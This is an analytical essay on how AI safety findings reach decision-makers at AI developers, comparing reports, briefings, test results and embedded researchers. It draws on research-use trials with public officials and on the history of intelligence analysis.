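# Which formats of safety research change decisions at AI developers

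## What does it mean for safety research to change a decision, and how can anyone tell?

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Researchers test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, try to bypass its safeguards, and look for signs that it deceives its users. Some work for developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Others work at universities, non-profits and specialist firms, or at UK AISI and US CAISI, the British and American government bodies that test advanced models.

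Safety research produces findings, such as that a particular filter fails against a particular trick or that a model lies about what it has done. Usually only the developer can do much about a finding, since only the developer can retrain the model, withhold it or put a better filter in front of it. The effect of a finding may therefore depend heavily on how it reaches the people who decide. It can come as a paper, a briefing, a failed test or a word from a visiting colleague, and these probably don't all work equally well. Comparing these formats requires knowing which decisions are open to change, who makes them, and what would count as evidence that a finding changed one.

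### What developers decide, and who decides it

Five kinds of decision are at stake.

- What to train, and whether to carry on training it. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).
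- Whether to release a model, and to whom. Between general release and no release there are halfway options, such as access for vetted customers only.
- Which safeguards to add. A safeguard is any measure that limits harm from a model: a misuse filter, a limit on access, a monitor.
- What to monitor, and how closely. Watching a model at work uses computing power. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in overhead, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.
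- Where to put staff and computing power, for which safety teams compete with everybody else in the company.

Developers make some of these decisions before a product launches. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has separate measures for research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment. A researcher who first sees a model shortly before its public release has missed the first two stages.

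Safety teams run the tests and write them up, but they do not make the final decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company began to rewrite in August 2026, sets out the process most clearly. Staff write one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, reads both and can recommend release, ask for more evaluation, or recommend other conditions or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

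At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's safety policy, decide whether to go ahead. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from management, after they have decided. The board and the trust must approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

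An outside researcher therefore rarely talks to the person who decides. The researcher's finding passes through a safety team's summary and an advisory group's recommendation, and it can become less persuasive at either step. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, advises developers to separate the staff who assess a model from those who build it, and to decide in advance who is responsible for acting on the results.

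### Frameworks, thresholds, system cards and risk reports

Both of those policies are safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviews developers' risk reports, compared the twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that nine contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting a release and eight contain conditions for halting development. Developers often revise their frameworks, and people disagree about how binding they are.

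A threshold is a capability level at which a model requires stated safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework has two, "High" and "Critical". In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in making known threats. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before release. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it could help an expert create a dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release.

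Frontier Model Forum describes three ways to work out whether a model has reached a threshold, which tend to cost more the more closely they replicate the real threat. Testers can compare the new model with an older one that the company already considers safe, and stop there if the new one scores lower. They can test for a specific skill that experts regard as the bottleneck, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. Or they can simulate a large part of the threat, giving the model to some novices and measuring how much more often they succeed than novices without it. All three leave room for judgement, so even a decision that appears to follow from a number usually depends on an argument as well.

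The public learns about this from two kinds of document. A system card is released with a model and describes its tests and safeguards. A risk report is the developer's argument about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report is to cover all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones, and explain why Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks. An outside body may then critique the developer's evidence and reasoning in an external review. Under Anthropic's policy, the reviewers see a version of the report with few or no redactions and publish their comments.

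### The formats

A format is the way a finding reaches those who decide. There are five, and each reaches them by a different route.

- A report is a written account, public or private, and it reaches a decision-maker as something to read, often in a summary by someone else.
- A briefing is a presentation to the people concerned, who can question the researcher on the spot.
- A test result is a measurement of one model or safeguard, and it enters the developer's own paperwork for a decision, where a threshold may already lay down what should follow.
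- An embedded researcher has an employer elsewhere but works for a time inside the company, with access to its staff and systems, and can take a finding straight to the team responsible.
- A joint exercise is a test or simulation that outside researchers and the developer's staff carry out together, so that the people who would have to fix a problem are there when it appears.

An external review counts as a report. Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. It normally yields test results, but it becomes a joint exercise if the owner's staff take part.

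Real arrangements mix these. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the arrangement includes a secure environment on the company's premises, discussions with employees, a procedure for disputes and rules for publication. A single finding from such a pilot might reach the company first in conversation, then as a test result, then in a published report. If the company acts on the finding, it is hard to tell how much each of these contributed to the decision.

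### Using research to choose, to think and to justify

The American sociologist Carol Weiss addressed the same problem in government in a 1979 article, arguing that people who ask whether officials "use" research can mean at least seven different things. AcaWiki's summary of the article, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, lists them. People may apply a discovery simply because it exists. Officials may look to research to solve a problem they already have. Researchers may be one group among many, including journalists, planners and interest groups, trying to make sense of an issue together. Partisans may use research to support a position they already hold. An agency may commission research for reasons unrelated to its content, such as deflecting criticism. Ideas from research may gradually spread into general thinking over the years. Research may also follow the intellectual fashions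 of its time, so that influence runs both ways.

Weiss's seven meanings of research use are more than we need to sort cases, so we use three categories. Instrumental use means using a finding to choose an action, which covers Weiss's first two meanings. Conceptual use means using a finding to change how people understand a problem. Symbolic use means using research to justify a choice already made, which includes partisans using it to support their position and agencies using it to deflect criticism.

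All three kinds of use have counterparts at AI developers. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI described an instrumental use, explaining that further evaluations had led it to place its model Astra at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which called for stronger safeguards. Later that month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It modeled this documentation on the safety cases used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. This looks like conceptual use, because the argument rests on an idea about what a developer owes before it trains, not on a single finding. Symbolic use would be a company fixing its launch date, then commissioning an outside test and quoting the most favorable sentence from the results in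 its announcement.

Symbolic use sometimes has value. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) points out that once policymakers argue from evidence, their opponents can hardly ignore it and may answer with evidence of their own. Similarly, a company that advertises a favourable test invites people to examine it.

Weiss did not expect much instrumental use. She wrote that a study could settle a decision directly only if the decision was well defined, someone had the authority to make it, the issue depended at least partly on information, and there was agreement about which information was missing. The research also had to fit the circumstances of the choice, have a clear and well-supported answer, arrive while the deciders were still considering the question, make sense to them, and not offend strong political interests. She called it "wildly optimistic"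 to hope that commissioned research would regularly meet these conditions. When studies did affect decisions directly, the decisions were usually narrow and low-level.

Later observers of government mostly agree. Carrie Conaway, who has spent her career connecting research with policy, thinks conceptual use is probably far more common than instrumental use. Researchers who followed US federal policymakers over time also found mainly conceptual use, as they explain in the William T. Grant Foundation's *One more take on the conceptual use of research evidence*.

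It is uncertain whether this applies to AI developers. A safety framework meets several of Weiss's conditions in advance by defining the decision, naming the people who make it and identifying the information they need. A chief executive can also act in an afternoon, without the coalition a legislature needs. But frameworks don't make findings clear-cut, and a company with a launch date has strong interests of its own. If Weiss's pattern does hold, we would expect safety research to lead developers to patch many filters but cancel very few training runs.

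### Why influence is hard to establish

A finding changed a decision if the company would have acted differently without it, but nobody observes what the company would have done. A company that adds a safeguard after a finding may have been about to add it anyway. A finding may also persuade executives to keep a cautious plan they were about to drop, in which case it mattered a great deal but produced no visible change.

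Decisions also have several causes. In August 2026, OpenAI announced tighter security and monitoring in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing both a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. Only the evidence about Astra was a test result, and an outsider cannot tell whether it would have been enough on its own. Perhaps the people who made the decision could not tell either. The National Research Council doubts that users of research can sharply separate the ways they use it. They may not even know that they are using it. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) gives the example of a school district that adopts a curriculum without being aware of the research behind it.

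Confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to tell why a developer made a decision. OpenAI undertakes to record its advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary, but the public has no such right. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. Outsiders can struggle to establish even whether a team exists, which should be easier than establishing the motive for a decision. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

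Finally, companies choose what to publish. Both OpenAI and Anthropic reserve the right to redact material, for instance to protect intellectual property or public safety. These reasons can be good, but redaction leaves the same gap in the public record whatever the reason. An invented example shows how large that gap can be.

Suppose a company receives 40 findings in a year and acts on 10 of them. It publishes 8 of those 10, but only 2 of the 30 it didn't act on.

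| Invented example | Published | Unpublished | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company acted | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Company did not act | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| All findings | 10 | 30 | 40 |

An outsider who reads everything the company has published sees 10 findings, 8 of which led to action, and concludes that the company acts on 80% of what it learns, when the true rate is 25%.

The size of the distortion depends on how much more likely the company is to publish a finding it acted on than one it didn't. The company publishes 80% of the findings it acted on and about 6.7% of the rest, a ratio of 12. The true odds that a finding led to action are 10 to 30, or 1 to 3. Among published findings the odds are 12 times higher, or 4 to 1, so 80% of published findings led to action. Readers who knew the ratio could divide the published odds by it to recover the true odds, but they can't work it out from the published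 cases, however many there are.

The public record can also understate how often research changes decisions. Outside researchers have a motive to publicise findings that a company ignored, and a company may keep quiet about a fix to avoid drawing attention to the flaw. If 20 of the 30 ignored findings became public but only 2 of the 10 that changed a decision did, the public rate would be 2 in 22, or about 9%.

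Selective publication distorts comparisons between formats most. Suppose outside reports and confidential test results each lead to action a quarter of the time. The outside researchers publish all their reports, while the company chooses which test results to publish, as in the table. Test results will then look more than three times as effective as reports (80% against 25%), although the two are equally effective. External review helps a little, because a reviewer who has seen the full document can judge whether the redactions matter, but it doesn't help with findings left out of the document.

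### Three grades of evidence

We can't observe what a developer would have decided without a particular finding, so a practical alternative is to ask who says the finding influenced the decision. On that basis, cases fall into three grades.

- Documented change: the researchers and the developer both say that the finding changed the decision.
- Reported change: only one side says so.
- Sequence only: the decision followed the finding, and neither side has publicly connected them.

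Accounts from both the researchers and the company are better evidence than one alone, because the researchers know what they told the company and when, and the company knows what it had planned before. But both benefit from saying that the company listened, since this makes the company look responsible and the researchers look effective. Researchers who depend on the company for access have a further reason not to dispute that account. A documented change is usually the best evidence available, but it falls short of proof. When a company's own staff made the finding, their agreement with the company's decision-makers counts as one side's account unless an outsider who has seen the evidence confirms it. By this standard, OpenAI's changes of August 2026 are a reported change, attributed partly to a test result and partly to an incident.

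A company's claim that safety research changed a decision is more believable if the company admits that an outsider found a flaw its own staff had missed than if it praises its own diligence. It also helps if the company gives the finding, the measure and the date, because other people can check those details, unlike a general statement such as "we value the input of external experts".

A decision that merely follows a piece of research is weak evidence that the research caused it, though a rule announced beforehand can strengthen that evidence. The National Research Council's example of truly direct use is the US census, whose results determine by formula how many seats each state gets in Congress, so nobody needs to interview a legislator to know that the count caused the change. A threshold works a little like that when the developer has committed to a specific response and then carries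 it out. The resemblance is limited because the developer also judges whether the model has reached the threshold.

The grades measure how strong the evidence is that research changed a decision, not how large the change was. A reworded paragraph in a system card can get a higher grade than a halted training run if the research's influence on the wording is documented and the halt is only known to have come after the research. Nobody can calculate a success rate from the graded cases, because findings that a company read and set aside mostly leave no case to grade.

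## Do reports and briefings change what public officials do?

Researchers can use randomised trials with public officials to follow up findings whether or not the officials used them. They randomly choose which officials receive a piece of research and later check what all of them did. Because the two groups differ only by chance, the officials who received nothing show roughly what the others would have done without the research.

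Few trials have tested how reports and briefings affect officials, and some of them measure only what officials believe. Researchers can ask an official about a programme minutes after describing it, but finding out whether the programme is running can take a year or more and many phone calls.

### What officials believe

A policy brief, a few pages that summarise research for busy people, is about the cheapest way to reach an official. *What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?* (Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues, 2012) tested one about agricultural programmes. According to IDS, the British development institute where Beynon worked, the team emailed more than 75,000 people, of whom 807 took part. Participants read one of several versions of the brief or joined a control group. The journal version of the study, *What is the impact of a policy brief?* (Masset, Gaarder and colleagues, 2013), reported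 that the brief helped some readers form an opinion but found no evidence that it changed existing beliefs. The participants were highly educated volunteers, who were probably more willing to read about research than most officials.

Officials revise their estimates when researchers give them a specific number to compare with their own guess. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors, to guess how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores in their town. They then showed each official the result of one real study, picked at random from four. On average, officials moved their guesses about a third of the way towards the study's result, though about a quarter of them didn't change their guess at all. Officials also gave up lottery tickets worth about $36, on average, to see a result.

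Whether a third of the way is too much or too little depends on how sure the official was and how precise the study is. Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a belief, gives the new estimate as

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

where k is the variance of the official's old estimate divided by the sum of that variance and the study's. Variance here measures uncertainty. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 points and then reads a study that found 6. If the official and the study are equally uncertain, k is 1/2 and the official should settle on 4. If the study's variance is three times as large, k is 1/4 and the answer is 3.

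The Brazilian officials gave larger studies more weight, but apparently less than they should have. Under simple assumptions, the weight on a study relative to the weight on the old estimate should grow in proportion to the study's sample size. A study from Colombia had 10.9 times as many participants as one from Jamaica, but the officials gave it only 1.8 times as much relative weight.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found a similar problem among 400 people at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Participants paid too little attention to confidence intervals, the ranges that show how uncertain a result is. They also changed their beliefs more when results were better than expected than when they were worse. Together, these biases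 could lead someone to expect a programme's effect to be almost 10% larger than Bayes' rule would justify, with a range of uncertainty 31% too narrow. Policymakers began more optimistic and more confident than researchers, although they knew less about the programmes. Reporting a study's sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval is an easy partial remedy, because people then responded more sensibly to precision.

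Hjort and colleagues found no such preference for good news among Brazilian officials, and no sign of confirmation bias, the habit of reading evidence as support for what one already thinks. *Biased Policy Professionals*, by Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, did find ideologically driven confirmation bias among staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. The subject may partly explain the difference, since few mayors have a political stake in how much a nursery programme raises test scores.

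### From belief to action

Hjort and colleagues ran a second, larger experiment to see whether research would change what municipalities did. In late 2016, mayors about to begin a four-year term gathered for a convention in Brasília. The researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local instructor explained the letters, showed a template and presented the results of several trials. The mayors could ask questions and left with a printed brief. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and got an answer from 81%.

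About 32% of municipalities in the control group used reminders. Attending the session raised that figure by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points. Roughly six in ten mayors who attended still went without reminders.

The estimate applies only to mayors who attended, who were 37.9% of those invited. Across all the invited municipalities, the increase was about 4 points. A persuasive briefing that many invitees miss can achieve less than a duller one that everybody attends, so attendance matters when comparing formats. The written brief did not make up for the low attendance, because relatively few of the absent mayors clicked the link to it that the researchers later emailed them.

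The session also had a lasting effect on beliefs. Attendees had been told that the effect of the letters was 12%. More than a year later, the control group's estimates were off by about 7 percentage points on average, and attendance reduced that error by about a fifth. Tax officials in the same municipalities also became more accurate, so mayors had evidently passed the information on to the people who would have to send the letters.

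The evidence itself may have had little influence on the mayors. Perhaps the session merely reminded them that unpaid taxes were a problem, although one might then expect them to try other remedies too, and the researchers saw no rise in financial incentives for paying on time. Hjort and colleagues also accept that a recommendation with no studies behind it might have worked equally well.

### Why cities drop results that work

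The mayors learned about research done elsewhere, but officials who have tested an idea on their own residents should be easier to convince. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 such tests in 30 US cities. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began inside the British government, had helped city departments test new wording for letters, emails and texts, for instance to get more people to pay an overdue bill. Conditions favoured adoption because city staff had helped design each trial, legal and political objections had come up before it began, and the consultants delivered a short report and a presentation at the end. Two to six years later, the cities had adopted the tested wording in 20 of the 73 cases, or 27%.

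The strength of the evidence made little difference overall. Cities adopted 25% of the messages that had done no better than the alternative, 25% of those with a positive but statistically uncertain effect, and 30% of those with a clear positive effect. Whether the city had already been sending some version of the message before the trial predicted adoption much better. Cities adopted the new wording 67% of the time when they had, and 12% of the time when the trial had introduced a new message. DellaVigna and colleagues had asked 118 people, mainly researchers and staff of similar consultancies, to forecast the results. On average, they expected a gap of 11 percentage points between these two rates, but the actual gap was 55.

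The percentages in the paper are detailed enough to work out the numbers behind them:

| | Clear improvement in the trial | No clear improvement |
|---|---|---|
| City already sent the message | adopted 9 of 10 | adopted 5 of 11 |
| Message was new | adopted 1 of 23 | adopted 5 of 29 |

Evidence seemed to matter only where it could improve an existing routine. The numbers in each group are small, but the difference between 9 of 10 and 1 of 23 is hard to attribute to chance.

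DellaVigna and colleagues explain this by splitting the decision in two. A city first has to decide to send a message at all, which means finding staff, a mailing list and a slot in the calendar. Then it has to choose the words. If the city sends a tax notice every March, it has already made the first decision, and inserting the better wording takes almost no work. If the notice existed only because of the trial, it ends with the trial unless someone takes it on. The results fit this explanation, since cities that dropped a new message sent nothing in its place.

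The gap was just as large for emails and texts, so postage can't be the reason. It was still about 59 points between trials within the same city, so it isn't simply that well-run cities both send more letters and pay more attention to evidence. But nobody assigned existing letters to cities at random, so some unmeasured difference between departments could still account for part of the gap.

Not knowing the results doesn't seem to have been the problem either. Years later, 14 of the 15 staff members who said they remembered the result of their trial recalled it correctly. The researchers also asked staff from cities that had dropped a successful message, and 45 officials elsewhere, what would help most. Both groups ranked priority from decision-makers first, and stronger evidence and simple reminders last. One respondent said evaluation came on top of people's regular jobs, so if the manager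 doesn't expect it, "it falls off their priority list".

Some trials influenced communications other than the ones they tested. One department stopped sending the court-hearing reminders it had tested but began using similar wording for citations. DellaVigna and colleagues found such wider uses, including cities that went on to run trials of their own, in 22% of cases. That count depends on what city staff chose to mention, but wider uses were no more likely where a message already existed, as one would expect if people had kept the idea but stopped sending the letter.

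### Does closer contact help?

If information alone often fails, one remedy is to send a person with it. *A randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of knowledge translation* (Dobbins, Hanna and colleagues, 2009) tested this in 108 Canadian public health departments, divided at random into three equal groups. The first group had only a website of research reviews, including seven on helping children keep a healthy weight. The second had the website and received seven weekly emails, each linking to one of those seven reviews and a short summary. The third had the website, the emails and a knowledge broker, a specialist who helps an organisation find, interpret and apply research. The broker contacted each department at least once a month, offered each a visit of a day or two, and ran regional workshops.

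The groups did not differ significantly on the main measure, officials' own rating of how far research had influenced a recent decision. A more concrete measure was how many of eleven recommended policies and practices a department had in place. On that measure, the email group gained 1.67 more than the website group (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 2.97), and the departments with a broker gained nothing. However, the email group had started about one policy behind the website group, so it finished only about 0.7 ahead, and some of its gain may have been a return to its normal level.

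This result is limited evidence against personal contact, because the departments received little of it. One full-time broker served 30 departments, which left less than two weeks of work for each over the year, and about 30% of departments engaged only a little or not at all. Some health services host researchers in residence for months at a time, which provides much more contact. Dobbins and colleagues suspect that the broker spent the time teaching people to appraise research, which may have slowed decisions during the trial. They also found that the broker seemed to help departments that placed little value on research, while the emails worked best in departments that already valued it. That comparison rests on small groups and needs repeating, but it is plausible that an office that already wants evidence only needs to be sent the right document.

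*The effectiveness of knowledge translation strategies used in public health*, a 2012 systematic review, covered five randomised trials. A strategy changed practice in only one of them, the trial by Dobbins and colleagues.

A later experiment in the US Congress was a better test of contact between researchers and officials because it started from what the officials wanted. *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiment, which involved 96 congressional offices. Staff in the offices randomly assigned to the programme explained what they were working on in child and family policy, and the team then arranged meetings with researchers who knew the subject. The other offices received publicly available research materials. Demand had been high in an earlier pilot, in which ten offices made 79 separate requests for evidence, according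 to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*.

About six months later, staff in the programme rated conceptual use of research 7% more valuable than the control group did, but rated instrumental and symbolic use no more valuable. About 23% more of the offices in the programme than in the control group introduced a child and family bill whose text mentioned research.

A bill can mention research without having changed because of it. Crowley and colleagues counted any bill that cited studies or called for new ones, whether or not it would have proposed anything different without them, and most bills never become law. Legislators can also choose studies that support what they already want. Researchers who analysed 25 years of US policy documents found very little overlap between the studies that Democrats and Republicans cite, according to The Journalist's Resource. The programme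 has since spread to Texas, but the 2025 evaluation *Preparing public health researchers to interact with state-level legislators* measured what researchers had learned from their training, not whether legislators did anything different.

### Timing, a ready-made action and low cost

None of these trials randomized the timing, but the more successful ones were well timed. The Brazilian mayors were about to take office and hadn't yet settled into habits. The congressional offices heard from researchers about subjects the offices had chosen. Dobbins and colleagues also cite earlier work in which policymakers made more use of assessments they had asked for and received while still deciding.

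The officials who acted usually had something ready to use. The mayors left the session with a template. The US cities that kept their new wording only had to paste it into a letter they were already sending. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalyzed the Brazilian data and found signs that the session had worked much better in municipalities that already sent letters, but a model that assumed no such difference fit the data about as well.

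All the adopted changes were also cheap. Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they cost little and offend few people, and the Behavioural Insights Team tested only changes a city could plausibly keep. Because timing, a ready-made action and low cost mostly occurred together, we can't tell how much each contributed. The trials also don't show whether reports or briefings work better. The mayors who attended got a talk, a discussion, a template and a brief together, and no group was assigned to receive only the brief.

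### How far this applies to AI developers

AI developers closely resemble governments in some ways. A developer's chief executive has a good deal of personal power over a release, as Brazilian mayors have over policy. A test of a company's own model is local evidence, like a city's trial of its own letter. Developers also have routines that a finding might fit into, such as regular updates to misuse filters and tests before each launch.

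The comparison is weakest where money is involved. A reminder letter costs little and brings in taxes, which the mayors had told the researchers they wanted, so acting on the evidence also served their interests. Acting on a finding that a model can help people break into computer networks may mean spending more on monitoring, refusing paying customers or postponing a launch. Hjort and colleagues warn that even in government, changed beliefs may not lead so readily to policies that are costly, technically demanding or politically sensitive. If a free session persuaded roughly one attending mayor in ten to use a cheap and profitable letter, a similar briefing would probably persuade fewer than one executive in ten to delay a flagship model.

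Competition adds a difficulty that the mayors in the trials didn't face. A mayor could send tax reminders without worrying about what other mayors would do or losing residents to the next town, but a company that holds back a model may lose customers and staff to a rival. Its executives may also believe the finding and still go ahead because they expect a rival's model to pose the same danger soon, and more evidence about their own model wouldn't change that reasoning.

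Inertia may also have a different effect at a developer with a launch date, where carrying on as usual means releasing the model. In US cities, it meant that a new letter never went out again. A finding that fits the developer's existing process, such as a better filter to install before release, could be adopted as easily as new wording in an old letter. A finding that requires the company to stop has to overcome that process, unless the company's routine already includes holding up the launch after a failed test until someone deals with it.

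DellaVigna and colleagues suspect that many firms also fail to act on online experiments comparing two versions of a product, because someone still has to decide to switch. Only systems that adopt the winning version automatically would remove this obstacle. A threshold in a safety framework removes it only partly, because the threshold still depends on judgement.

DellaVigna and colleagues collected a few figures on companies, which give little reason to think that firms adopt evidence-backed practices more readily than cities do. In Pakistan, 14% of soccer-ball makers took up a more efficient production method after researchers showed them evidence for it. None of ten sites of a US car rental firm began varying prices by the age of the car. But Indian textile plants were still using 46% of 38 standard management practices nine years after consultants had introduced them. These were all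 proposals for running the business better, and firms ought to be easier to persuade of those than of proposals for running it more cautiously.

Many mayors had apparently never seen the evidence on reminder letters, but a developer's safety staff may know about a weakness before any outsider reports it. In that case another report adds little, and the more likely obstacle is the one city staff named in the survey, that nobody senior has decided the problem deserves people and time. An outsider who finds a flaw that nobody inside had noticed is better placed to change a decision than the researchers who briefed the mayors, particularly if the flaw is easy to fix.

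There are too few AI companies to settle these questions by repeating the Brazilian trial on them. A trial would need about 360 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in adoption from 32% to 42%, even if everyone attended the briefing. However, a single developer could randomly split its findings about non-urgent problems, send half to the responsible team as written reports and present the other half in person, then count how many of each the team had fixed three months later. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would still take hundreds of findings, but a dozen or so in each half would probably be enough to detect one as large as the gap between the old and new letters in the US cities.

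## What have intelligence agencies learned about advising decision-makers?

Intelligence agencies advise governments on high-stakes decisions. Their analysts combine secret and public information about other countries and tell presidents, ministers and generals what they think it means, but leave the choice of policy to them. The evidence on how well this works comes mostly from former officials, inquiries and declassified documents rather than randomised trials, and many of those officials had their own records to defend.

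### How close should analysts be to policy?

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, gave the most influential American answer in his 1949 book *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*. He had helped run a wartime research unit that moved to the State Department in 1945. The department then scattered the unit's researchers among the policy bureaus, where they worked directly for the officials they were supposed to inform. Kent resigned, according to *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* by Jack Davis, who later served under him at the CIA.

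Kent thought analysts should give policymakers expert knowledge of the outside world and, if asked, analyse their options without recommending one. To do that, analysts needed to know what the policymakers were trying to achieve, and he conceded that too much distance from them was a greater danger than too little. He thought good management could fix most of the problems of working directly for a policymaker, such as a stream of trivial questions, but that nothing could stop analysts from bending their conclusions towards what the boss hoped or feared. He therefore recommended a separate organisation whose staff would work hard to stay in touch with its readers.

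Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had briefly run a Latin American research branch in the organisation that became the CIA, reviewed the book the same year and disagreed with most of it. He complained that analysts were obsessed with prediction and treated the future as already fixed. One of his examples was a forecast of the day Charles de Gaulle would come to power. Kendall wanted analysts to identify the factors that would decide whether de Gaulle did so and explain how outsiders could influence them. He also wanted analysts to consider alternatives to current American policy, and to write for elected leaders instead of mid-level government planners.

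Davis found too little evidence to conclude that the two men ever held a real debate, and thinks Kendall was almost alone in his views at the time. He sees no need to choose between their views, because analysts can spend most of their careers as scholars and still join a policy team for a year, or even a day, provided nobody presents their work there as an intelligence assessment.

### What distance costs

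The CIA's later history suggests that Kent was right about the danger of too much distance between analysts and decision-makers. In the 1950s, the briefing books for President Eisenhower's regular national security meetings drew on the agency's estimates, so officials had a reason to read and comment on drafts. For part of the decade, the head of CIA analysis also shared a car to work with the State Department's head of policy planning. President Kennedy made decisions less formally, and analysis often arrived too late. The CIA moved to the Virginia suburbs at about the same time. By the 1970s, according to Davis, many analysts assumed that good work would attract attention on its own, while President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger increasingly bypassed them.

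Robert Blackwill, an American ambassador, told a class of CIA managers in 1987 that as a policy official he had never read their analysts' papers. He said the analysts hadn't known what he was trying to do, so they couldn't help him do it.

Robert Gates, who ran CIA analysis from 1982 to 1986, tried to close the gap. He wanted every assessment to explain what it meant for American policy and preferably to identify an opportunity or a threat. Experienced analysts resisted, often citing Kent. Even so, over the following years the agency wrote many more memos at officials' request, and briefed them and talked with them informally more often. *Synthesizing with Clients*, an article on the CIA's website, suggests that only analysts feared this closeness. The fear may still be justified, because policymakers who like agreeable analysis have little reason to complain about getting it.

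Some in the profession would now accept the risk. Carmen Medina, a former deputy head of analysis at the CIA, argued in 2007 that analysts who must choose between detachment and influence should choose influence. Pherson and Pherson explain that she distinguished neutrality, which requires some distance, from integrity, which means giving the most complete answer even when the reader won't like it.

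Independence still has practical benefits. Davis points out that independent analysts have time to study subjects that nobody in government needs until a crisis. They can also serve rival departments evenly, and Congress is more likely to trust them.

### How analysis bends

In *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), published by the US think tank FPRI, intelligence scholar Joshua Rovner describes two ways the relationship between intelligence agencies and decision-makers can fail. One is neglect, in which leaders ignore analysis or pick out the parts they like. The other is politicisation, the manipulation of intelligence to reflect policy preferences. Analysts who isolate themselves to avoid politicisation make neglect more likely.

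Politicisation rarely involves threats. Paul Pillar, who coordinated American intelligence assessments on the Middle East from 2000 to 2005, argues that analysts usually know what their leaders want to hear without being told. He explains in *The Perils of Politicization* that a compliment from a senior policymaker is one of the best things that can happen to an analyst, and compliments tend to go to work that supports current policy. An agency that annoys the president once also finds it riskier to do so again.

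Pillar's example is John McCone, who led the CIA under Kennedy. In 1962 the agency had judged that the Soviet Union probably wouldn't put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the mistake weakened McCone's standing. A few months later he received a pessimistic draft estimate on Vietnam and told the analysts to take account of officials who were more optimistic, so they revised it. When the situation in Vietnam deteriorated, McCone apologised to the analysts.

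An inquiry that asks analysts whether anyone directly pressured them will therefore miss most of the problem. Pillar made this point about the Iraq inquiries at an event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*. He thought it was more revealing that drafts in line with policy had passed internal review more easily than drafts that contradicted it. A policymaker's critical question is harder to interpret, because it may be a legitimate complaint about weak analysis. Davis acknowledges in *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations* that analysts struggle to distinguish such complaints from political pressure.

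British analysts work much closer to ministers than American analysts do to their leaders. Lamanna (2011), in *Theoretical Reasons for Variations in the Intelligence-Policymaking Distance in the United States*, argues that American analysts keep their distance because American politics creates stronger incentives to politicise their work. If so, measuring the danger of working closely with leaders by simply comparing the two countries would make distance look less useful than it is, much as hospitals can look dangerous because sick people go there.

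### Estimates, daily briefs and rival teams

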